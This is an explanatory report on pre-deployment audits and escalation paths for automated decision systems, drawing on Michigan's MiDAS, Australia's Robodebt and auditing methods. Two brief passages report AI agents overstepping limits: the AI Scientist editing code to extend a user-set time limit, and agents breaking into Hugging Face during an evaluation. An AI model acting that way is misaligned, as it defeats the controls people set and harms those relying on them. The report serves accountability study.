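# Audits and escalation paths for autonomous decision systems: the case made by civil-society researchers

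## What is being asked for, and who asks for it

An autonomous decision system, which much of the literature calls an "automated decision system", is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Lenders use these systems to score applicants, welfare agencies to determine who qualifies for benefits, and companies have begun to let them answer complaints and pay or refuse refunds. Since 2008, legal scholars and civil-society researchers have asked, in several forms, for two safeguards before such a system goes into use. One is an audit whose findings can stop the release. The other is an escalation path, a route fixed in advance for sending doubtful or disputed cases, and warnings about the system, to a named person with the power to act on them.

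An invented but ordinary case shows where an audit and an escalation path would each apply. An airline moves a flight by nine hours, and a passenger who can no longer use it asks the airline's support chat for a refund. The chat runs on a language model with access to the booking records and the refund rules. Under those rules, passengers can get a refund for a cancelled flight or a long delay, but her booking is labelled "rescheduled", which the rules don't mention. The software refuses the refund, offers a voucher and closes the case, and when she writes again, the same software answers.

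An audit would have taken place weeks earlier, before launch. Someone would have run made-up complaints through the system, including some about rescheduled flights, and compared its answers with what the airline's rules grant. The findings would have included the wrong refusal, and the airline would have had to fix it before it affected any passenger. An audit catches this error only if someone thinks to test rescheduled flights, which is one reason for wanting an escalation path as well. The escalation path would have operated during the chat itself. It needs a trigger, the condition that sends a case to a reviewer, which here might be a passenger disputing a refusal or a label that the rules do not cover. The reviewer must be able to pay the money, so an employee who can only apologise and read out the same screen would not qualify.

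### Audit, impact assessment, human in the loop, appeal

Two organisations are involved in the refund chat. The builder developed the system, and the deployer, here the airline, uses it on its customers, staff or claimants. Much of the argument is about what each of them is obliged to do, and it easily becomes confused when people use one word for several different safeguards.

An audit examines a system against a stated standard and produces findings that others can check. In its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), the research institute Data & Society told the US government that the standard might be a claim by the developer, a norm from a standards body, the terms of a contract, or criteria that researchers set. The auditor asks whether the system functions properly by that standard. The refund software fails when measured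 against the airline's own rules, but the auditor would not ask whether those rules are fair, or whether passengers who write poor English give up sooner than the rest.

Those questions belong to an impact assessment, which is done before a system is used and forecasts whom it may harm and how the deployer will prevent or repair the harm. Data & Society distinguished how a system functions within its own parameters from its consequences for people outside them. It added that audits "will always be a largely technical exercise" and do not by themselves give a community what it needs to decide whether it wants the system. This is a problem for anyone who would base the decision to release a system on an audit alone. A certificate, in which an independent body states that a system has met published criteria, is useful to buyers but has the same limit.

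"Audit" has two other uses that cause confusion. An audit trail is a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. In recent writing on AI agents, "post-hoc auditing" means reviewing what the software did in a single run. An auditor may well need both kinds of material, but neither is a judgement on whether the system should go into use.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can stop, what the system does. At the airline, this might be an employee who clicks "approve" on every refusal. In principle, this employee sees every case, whereas a reviewer on an escalation path sees only the cases that a trigger has sent on. But the employee is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves, especially with several hundred refusals to clear in a day. The arrangement can therefore be less strict than it sounds.

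An appeal is a challenge that the affected person brings after a decision and that can lead to its reversal. She must know that something went wrong and have time to pursue it. An escalation path can start without her, when a doubtful record or a concerned employee triggers it before a refusal goes out. A complaint from her can also start one, and in that case the two overlap. Both matter most for high-stakes decisions, those that affect a person's income, work, housing, credit, health care, liberty or legal status. A decision about a refund is rarely high-stakes, though the process is much the same.

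### Scoring systems and agents

For most of its history, the demand concerned scoring and rule-based systems. A scoring system computes a number from a fixed set of facts about a person, and a cut-off turns that number into a decision. Because the designers settle this procedure beforehand, the law professor Danielle Citron could propose a fairly clear boundary in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that software applies rules, so agencies should not automate decisions that call for judgement. A person should decide where a statute provides that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead extenuating circumstances.

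AI agents have blurred that boundary. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which turns a goal into a plan and carries it out. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how agents change what people delegate. With older tools, people hand over an action, as a driver hands route-finding to a navigation app. Using an agent involves delegated discretion, in which people also hand over "the judgment involved in deciding what procedure should be followed".

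What the agent does can then differ from what the user asked for, a difference Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. It can arise in planning or in execution. In the refund case, the goal might be "resolve this passenger's request under company policy". The model turns that into steps: find the booking, find the rule, compare, reply. The plan may already be wrong, for instance if "resolve" becomes "close the ticket". The action layer, the part that operates the tools, then carries out the steps, and a search may return an old booking or a superseded version of the rules. The plan can also change midway as the agent meets an error or a missing record. In systems with several agents, one may pass incomplete information to another.

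Passi and Singh retell a real case involving the "AI Scientist", a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI for automating research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. The goal was legitimate, and nobody had written a rule telling the software to do this. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but expect the remaining failures to be harder to notice, because people relax around a system that is nearly always right.

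This matters for both safeguards. A test that checks only final answers can pass an agent that reached the right answer by an unacceptable route, and a trigger based only on outcomes can fire after the damage is done. However, the laboratory is a poor model for the airline in one respect. The scientist who supervises an agent also gave it the goal, and can at least inspect its work and stop it. The passenger gave the refund agent no instructions, and she cannot see its steps or stop it. For her, delegated discretion means that someone else has delegated a judgement about her, and she can use only the oversight the airline has built in.

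### How the demand took shape

Citron wrote about the software that American states were using by 2008 to end people's Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare payments. Programmers had changed the rules, mostly unintentionally, when they translated them into code. In Colorado, a programming error put unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients who relied on Medicaid. Citron reported that contractors had not adequately tested the Colorado system, or a similar one in Texas, before launch. She proposed that independent policy experts design hypothetical cases with known correct outcomes, and that agencies run them before launch and whenever policy changed. Contracts would bar states from accepting a system that failed. For people already facing a decision, she wanted audit trails, training for hearing officers about automation bias, and a requirement that those officers explain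 in detail any reliance on the computer's finding.

Her proposal already contains most of what was demanded later. The release test has consequences, and a person with authority hears the disputed case. She did not propose that the system itself trigger a hearing, so the claimant still had to ask for one. Six years later, in *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scoring systems, asking that regulators be able to test them and that individuals get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misclassify them.

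In 2018 the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, moved attention from the single case to the decision to buy. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took the environmental impact statement as their model. A public agency would

- assess its existing and proposed systems for harm and bias,
- arrange for outside researchers to review them over time,
- publish what it had and what it planned before acquiring a system, and
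- take public comments and answer open questions.

Governments would give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct. This was meant to cover systems that never pass through ordinary purchasing, such as the software that the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The scheme lets officials and the public object before a contract is signed, but it sets no fixed standard that a system must meet and includes no automatic veto. Governments adopted the assessment more readily than the public argument around it. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021), Canada came to require its agencies to complete a checklist version, and Data & Society later described the Canadian tool as a self-assessment.

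The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used the phrase "fallback and escalation" in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* calls for timely access to human consideration and remedy when an automated system fails, makes an error, or produces a result that people wish to contest. Its familiar example is a call centre where a caller can dial zero for an operator. If the reviewer overrules the system, the new decision must reach every component that holds the old one, and someone must undo the consequences of the old decision. Where delay does harm, as with software that can withhold wages, a human reviewer should be available immediately. Alongside this human route, the *Blueprint* calls for testing before deployment, with the possibility of not deploying at all.

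The Blueprint was not binding, as its disclaimer stated. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's separate executive order on AI, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). A notice published the next day, *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, reported that the Blueprint was no longer on the White House website. The Conference Board, a business research group, judged the Blueprint "likely no longer operative" in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

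Parts of the idea survived in a stronger form. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even when a human is in the loop. According to a summary in the National Law Review, agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and offer remedies or appeals. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* adds that the human review must be timely. An agency that falls short must stop using the AI function, a step the Blueprint could not require. However, each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, limited pilot programmes can be exempt, and the memorandum does not apply to private companies, such as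 an airline handling refunds.

By 2026 the advocates were addressing private deployers directly. Passi and Singh ask organisations to make certain rights a condition of adopting an agent: access to the logs that bear on an incident, independent assessment, and clear duties to keep and disclose records. They also want each organisation to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it, and to give teams escalation paths. Their request differs somewhat from Citron's, because the audit rights apply largely after something has gone wrong and the escalation paths serve the employee who works with the agent more directly than the person its decisions affect. Anyone who wants both an audit that can stop a launch and a way for the passenger to get through has to combine the older texts with the newer one.

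### Who makes the case

The organisations make the same general demand but differ in emphasis. Data & Society, an independent non-profit institute, does empirical research and often stresses the power to contest automated decisions. In its 2023 submission, it asked for public documentation and consultation with affected people, and warned that a regulator who deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure harm. The AI Now Institute's early work focused on public agencies and procurement, and in 2017 it called for core agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems.

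The Algorithmic Justice League grew out of Joy Buolamwini's research on facial-analysis software and is mainly concerned with discrimination. It welcomed the Blueprint as a roadmap for greater consent and equity, in a response that The Nexus of Privacy quoted in *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in Washington, works largely through complaints to regulators, lawsuits and requests for government records. The Center for Democracy and Technology, also in Washington, has paid particular attention to disabled people, benefit claimants and workers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, has concentrated on method and designed an impact assessment for researchers seeking access to a National Health Service collection of medical images.

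"Civil society" describes the publishers better than it describes all the authors. Citron wrote her 2008 article as a law professor at the University of Maryland. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped develop the Blueprint while in government, is a professor at Brown University, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Of the four people who wrote AI Now's 2018 framework, Kate Crawford was then also a researcher at Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker worked at Google. Industry ties can give an author a close view of how companies build these systems, but they are also a reason to check whether a proposal places fewer demands on builders than on the agencies and firms that buy from them.

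## Why the safeguards should exist before deployment

An airline could release its refund software untested, wait for complaints and pay for whatever damage follows. Companies introduce a good deal of ordinary software in roughly this way. Anyone who wants an audit and an escalation path in place beforehand has to explain why a system that makes decisions about people deserves stricter treatment. The argument comes down to five premises:

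1. Autonomous decision systems fail in the ordinary course of their work, so a deployer should expect failures.
2. An error reaches many people before anyone notices it.
3. Some of the resulting harm is permanent.
4. A deployer has a hold over its vendor before it signs the contract, and loses much of it afterwards.
5. Unless the deployer gives someone authority over the system, blame for a failure falls on the nearest worker.

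Most of these premises can be tested against records from Michigan and Australia, where officials used software to look for benefit claimants who had under-reported their earnings. Each program applied a fixed rule to income data rather than relying on an AI agent, which makes the failures easier to trace.

### MiDAS: fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud by people claiming benefits and to set their penalties. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the rule behind many of the accusations. The agency averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded from the average that the claimant had worked in weeks for which they had reported no wages.

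In an invented example, a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks. Averaged over the quarter, her earnings are $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she earned nothing. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the $47 million system also had a fault in its data imports and often made accusations based on incomplete information.

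Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency later gave a figure of roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. State reviewers re-examined some of the cases in 2016 and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), that rate applied to decisions made by the computer system. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

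The cases that staff handled had about half the error rate, but they may have differed from the start, so the comparison does not measure what the staff contributed. It does show that human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision. An employee who applies a bad rule by hand gets the same wrong answer as an automated system, and one such rule, wage averaging, was behind 72 per cent of the 6,872 reversals, or about 4,900 cases.

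Claimants could appeal, but many struggled to do so. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars and that an audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), citing the Auditor General's first audit of MiDAS, reported that the queue of appeals awaiting a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, after the system had run for 22 months. That first audit was not published until February 2016.

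By May 2017 the agency had paid $722,093 in refunds. It owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases, because it had often collected nothing from the person it had accused. The refunds did not include damages for the effects of a false accusation.

An audit before launch would very probably have found the averaging error. Testing the system on hypothetical cases, as Citron had proposed five years earlier, would have been enough, because any claimant who worked for part of a quarter exposes the fault. An escalation path would have caught some of the other errors. In 15 per cent of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and obtained information that the agency had lacked, which a reviewer could have done before the accusation went out. It is harder to judge how much officials knew while the system ran. The queue of appeals was a warning, but it had begun to grow in June 2013,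 before MiDAS started, so it was not clear evidence of a problem with the software.

### Robodebt: the officials who had been told

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used much the same arithmetic. The royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method. The Department of Human Services obtained each benefit recipient's employer-reported income from the tax office. Software compared this with the income the recipient had declared, and if the two differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, often a full year. Any fortnight in which the average exceeded the permitted income produced a debt, to which the department could add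 a 10 per cent penalty.

The law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits during term could therefore "owe" money that she had received properly. Under the older process, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how debts were calculated and notified during the online phase.

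The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Officials had received advice that averaging conflicted with the law before the first letter went out, and warnings kept arriving, as the commission's chronology in the Tasmanian Times makes plain:

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
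| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out the word "averaging" and stated that no new legislation was necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact | The department launched the online system in full in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
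| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
| 2017 onwards | Tribunal members set aside debts that rested on averaging alone | The department corrected those cases and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
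| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 |

The practice ended five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total, including cancelled debts, at A$1.751 billion. A settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and the claimants went back to court when the commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the full cost to the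 government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The lawyers who advised on Robodebt in 2014 did what an audit before launch is meant to do. They compared the proposed method with the Social Security Act and identified the central fault, but they had no power to stop the launch. A later examination by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, made matters worse. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Employees of the department under investigation had contributed a good deal to that report, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

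There was also an escalation path of a sort, since a recipient who managed to appeal could reach a tribunal member with the power to cancel the debt. However, the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department neither appealed them nor changed the rule. The reviewers could decide individual cases but had no power over the system that produced them. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that earlier checks would have prevented the harm, and much stronger evidence that a check needs consequences officials cannot avoid.

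The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended some repairs of this kind. It said that legal advice on whether a scheme needs new legislation should accompany the proposal to Cabinet, that an agency should finalise draft advice within three months or record why it has not, and that significant tribunal decisions should reach senior officials. The commission also asked the government to consider a body with power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to halt them.

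Carney doubts that the reforms go far enough. He imagines a future scheme identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law, so a lawful scheme with an equally blatant mathematical error might survive a court challenge. In his view, the reforms have restored adequate routes for individual grievances but neglected harm that affects a whole class of people.

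### How the premises hold up

These systems often fail, but for different reasons. Passi and Singh warn that an agent may stray from its user's goal, whereas the software in Michigan and Australia failed mostly because it correctly applied a bad rule. The management professor Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that many troubling outcomes come from systems that work as their designers intended. So an auditor who checked only whether Robodebt's software followed its specification might well have passed it.

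Errors also multiply quickly, before anyone with authority acts. Robodebt's limited release covered about 1,000 recipients. When the scheme moved to full operation in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year. Newspapers were widely reporting false debts within about three months, but people with the power to stop the scheme chose not to. With agents, even an official willing to intervene may be too slow. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act faster than human oversight can intercept them.

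There is clear evidence that automated decisions can cause permanent harm. TRT World reports that the Australian inquiry linked at least three known suicides to Robodebt. A later refund also does not fully make up for someone having gone without food. Most wrong decisions about an airline ticket, though, can be put right with money and an apology. The risk of permanent harm therefore supports strict checks for high-stakes decisions, but gives little reason to apply the same checks to everything else.

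The claim about vendors has the least support. Passi and Singh's advice to secure audit rights before adopting an agent makes sense if a customer has more bargaining power before adoption than after. This is plausible, because a deployer that has retrained its staff and moved its records cannot easily leave its vendor. But neither Robodebt nor the Michigan case tests it. Robodebt began inside the department, and no contract forced officials to continue. Michigan's agency ended automatic fraud decisions when it chose to. A deployer can usually still switch a system off, but it may lose the means of finding out why the system went wrong.

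The premise about blame comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its designers. Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who supervise agents and are, in their words, "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". The airline employee who approves several hundred refusals a day is in this position. Her name is on any refusal that turns out to be unlawful, although she neither wrote the rule nor had time to check the booking.

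In Michigan and Australia, the agencies put claimants in that position more than staff. People who couldn't produce an old payslip were treated as debtors or fraudsters because of someone else's arithmetic error. Robodebt's compliance officers could do little to help because they were instructed to send people back to the website. So the premise holds if "worker" is widened to include whoever has the least power to object. Naming a reviewer is not an adequate remedy if the deployer gives her no time and no power to change the result, because she will then take the blame for errors she couldn't correct.

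### The case for acting afterwards

Critics of prior checks can accept most of this and still object to the timing, on the grounds that much of what goes wrong cannot be foreseen on paper. Since an agent can change its plan midway, no list of test cases covers everything it may do. Even Robodebt's simple software had faults that its design documents would hardly have revealed, such as deleting income details that people had already declared. Santoro describes an imaginary city that adopts a management platform, sees early gains, and then approves an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment gradually shifts towards high-performing neighbourhoods. Even a flawless audit before the first release could have missed this. Carney, who wants more control over automated welfare, calls front-end prevention "problematic" for mass decisions in human services, and notes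 that preventive protections have failed abroad, as have appeals and lawsuits.

Delay also harms people. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, leaders of the same Michigan unemployment agency presented the governor's office with a choice between paying benefits quickly and limiting the risk of overpayment. The agency later overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Audit* (2021). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) defended the agency on the grounds that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush money to people in financial difficulty. A careful audit in the spring of 2020 might have saved public money but left people who had lost their jobs waiting for money to pay the rent.

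Many economists and lawyers would put liability first. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its own system better than an outside auditor does. Suppose a fault has a one-in-ten chance of costing customers $10 million. The expected harm is $1 million, so a firm that expects to pay for all of it will spend $400,000 on a test that removes the fault. It will not spend $2 million on the same test, and it should not, because the test would cost more than the expected harm. Liability lets the firm find this balance without a regulator guessing the figures. Courts and tribunals can apply it to new technology, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice.

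### Staged release and the gaps in liability

Staged release is the usual answer to the difficulty of foreseeing a system's effects. The deployer first uses the system on a small group, studies what happens and extends it only if the results are good. The deployer can then observe much of what it would otherwise have to predict, and the first users get the system sooner. Even testing carries risk, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

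Staged release is a way of carrying out the audit and the escalation path, and it does not remove the need for them. Robodebt was released in stages. The department ran pilots and a manual version in 2015 and a limited online release from July 2016. The results should have stopped the expansion, because when only 40 per cent of people make contact, the software calculates most debts from averages that nobody has confirmed. The department expanded anyway, with user testing of the response screens planned for 2017, after the launch. A stage is useful only if someone has decided beforehand which results would prevent the next one, and a named person can enforce that decision.

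Small trials also miss rare faults. If a trial on 1,000 people produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Applied to the 866,857 reviews that Robodebt's planners first envisaged, that rate would produce about 2,600 wrong results. This is a good reason to keep an escalation path open after a successful trial, and to repeat the audit when an update gives the system new powers, as in Santoro's city.

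How serious the objection about delay is depends on what the system does. Michigan's emergency payments gave people money they urgently needed. MiDAS's fraud findings and Robodebt's debts took money away, and a six-month postponement would have cost honest claimants nothing. The government would have received its expected savings later, but it had little reason to hurry over debts that were already several years old.

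A more basic weakness of liability is that many losses never lead to a payment. If only a quarter do in the earlier example, the firm's expected bill falls from $1 million to $250,000, and the $400,000 test is no longer worth buying. In Australia, about 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, fewer than a quarter of the 526,000 who had received false debts, although the earlier refunds reached many more. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the new payments were due before the end of 2026, a decade after the full launch. The eventual cost of A$2.4 billion exceeded the A$1.7 billion that the original package was supposed to save over five years. But the ministers and officials who approved Robodebt did not pay that bill, so the prospect of it gave them little reason to be careful. A private firm, which pays from its own funds, should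 respond more strongly.

A person injured by an AI agent may not know whom to sue. Besides speed, Medsker and Virmani give two reasons: several companies may each control one link in the chain that led to the harm, and the law developed around human decisions taken one after another. They add that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the gaps as especially serious for the developers of the underlying models. Yet Medsker and Virmani also insist that people chose the training process, the permissions and the decision to deploy. If a deployer records those choices and names the people responsible before release, a court can use that record later, so liability and prior safeguards are less opposed in this respect than the debate suggests.

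The argument for requiring safeguards before deployment is strong where a system can accuse people, cut their income or deny them something they need. In Michigan, a test with a few dozen made-up claimants would have exposed the averaging, at trivial cost compared with tens of thousands of reviews. The argument is much weaker for emergency payments, where a deployer may reasonably test the system while it is already paying people, as long as a reviewer is available from the first day. For airline refunds, a small initial release backed by liability may be enough if the passenger whose flight moved by nine hours can reach someone who can pay her.

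## How an audit before deployment works, and what audits have achieved

Most faults are harder to find than the wage averaging in Michigan, so auditors need a method for deciding what to look for. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out such a method in detail in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Deborah Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, which counts Google among its partners, and her eight co-authors worked at Google. Their method is for companies auditing their own products before launch. They noted that outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has affected people. Outside auditors can often examine only the system's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets.

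### The internal audit, stage by stage

An audit before deployment borrows its method from aerospace, medicine and finance, where detailed records let an auditor reconstruct how a company made a product. Auditors judge the system against the company's own declared principles, such as safety, privacy and non-discrimination.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it will affect and which principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
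| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail and rate each risk | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

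To show the stages at work, Raji and colleagues invented a consultancy with two clients. One is a photo-booth company that wants software to take the picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors ask how much harm each product could do and barely examine the software itself. They bring in independent experts and members of marginalised groups, since engineers can overlook their own assumptions. At worst, the photo booth would annoy or exclude a customer, while a mistake in the child-abuse tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

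The mapping stage begins a "failure modes and effects analysis", a technique from safety engineering. The auditors list the ways the system could fail, and later rank each failure by its likelihood and harm. For the photo booth, they foresee that the software will miss some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. In the airline case from the start of this report, the list might include "the booking carries a label that the refund rules don't mention". If the airline often reschedules flights, that failure would rank high and the auditors would test for it early. Such a list is the best protection against leaving unusual cases untested.

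The auditors next review the records. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet gives similar information about the data. According to the photo-booth datasheet, about 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If records are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the engineers write them. The auditors then run tests, following the ranked list. They test the smile detector with images chosen to cause errors, and run varied profiles through the child-abuse tool to check whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty.

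After reflection, the consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, ask users for permission on the screen, and go ahead. It might postpone or cancel the child-abuse tool.

Raji and colleagues give the auditors no veto over either product. The audit team presents its findings to the company's leaders and draws up a repair plan with the engineers. The findings may persuade the leaders to abandon the product, but the leaders decide. The method also does not specify how bad a result must be to make a launch unacceptable. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results for two groups have to be. They answer only that companies could develop limits like those in safety engineering, where a project sets a tolerable level of risk. Without a limit, a manager under pressure can accept every finding and launch anyway. Citron's 2008 proposal was stricter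 here because it would have barred a state from accepting a contractor's system that failed its test cases.

Both clients are fictional, so the article explains a procedure without testing it. Internal reviews have ended at least one real project, a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned after a review found that it discriminated against women, according to Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) in *Who Audits the Auditors?* Companies seldom publish such reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often leaders overrule them.

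### The impact ratio

Hiring is also where auditors have settled most firmly on a single measurement. The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women to an interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. American enforcement agencies use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance at least 24 women to meet that threshold. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. For tools that give scores without selecting anyone, auditors in New York calculate the share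 of each group that scores above the median.

Now suppose that only 20 people apply, ten men and ten women, and the tool advances three men and two women. The rates are again 0.30 and 0.20 and the ratio is again 0.67, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1.0. Five places cannot be split evenly between men and women, so an employer who chose five applicants at random would always get a ratio of 0.67 or lower. Even in a sample of 300, a tool that treated men and women alike would by chance produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, about six or seven times in a hundred, slightly more often than the five in a hundred that statisticians usually tolerate.

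The ratio has other weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. It is based on how often people in each group are selected, not on whether the selections were correct. A fraud detector that wrongly accused half of all men and half of all women would have a perfect ratio of 1.0. A low ratio may reflect a real difference between the applicants, so it is a reason to investigate rather than a finding of fault. The ratio also covers only the groups that someone has chosen to count. In New York, the law requires figures for sex and race but not for age, disability or pregnancy.

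Missing data can matter more than any of this. Suppose another 50 applicants never stated their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assigning all such people to one group. If the 50 were all women and the tool rejected every one of them, it would have advanced 20 women out of 150, and the ratio would drop to 0.44. If it advanced all 50, the women's rate would be about one and a half times the men's. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports only 0.67 hides the uncertainty in that figure.

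### Internal, hired and independent auditors

Trust in such a figure should depend partly on who calculated it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who include Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms or in related research and advocacy. They distinguished between internal teams, firms that a company hires to audit it, and independent investigators with no contract with the company. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and fewer answered some of the questions, so the percentages are rough.

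| | Internal team | Hired firm | Independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None lacked the data or technical access they needed | 58% lacked some of it | 50% lacked some of it |
| Pay | A salary from the company | A fee from the company | No payment under contract with the company |
| Publication | The company rarely publishes the results | Client confidentiality often prevents it | Half always publish |

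The auditors with the best access are the least free to publish their findings. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told the researchers that she could not demand publication because clients "simply won't hire me". Her firm audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report.

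Researchers examined the code of pymetrics, another screening company, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results. But pymetrics had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Other academics objected in an open letter when the company marketed the study as a "third-party audit".

Independent investigators have exposed some of the best-known faults. Journalists at ProPublica showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But the product was already in use, which is usually the earliest point at which outsiders can obtain results. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that collecting data from websites was also legally risky, because American courts disagreed about whether it broke a computer-crime law. An independent audit generally comes too late to inform a release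 decision unless the builder or a regulator provides access before release.

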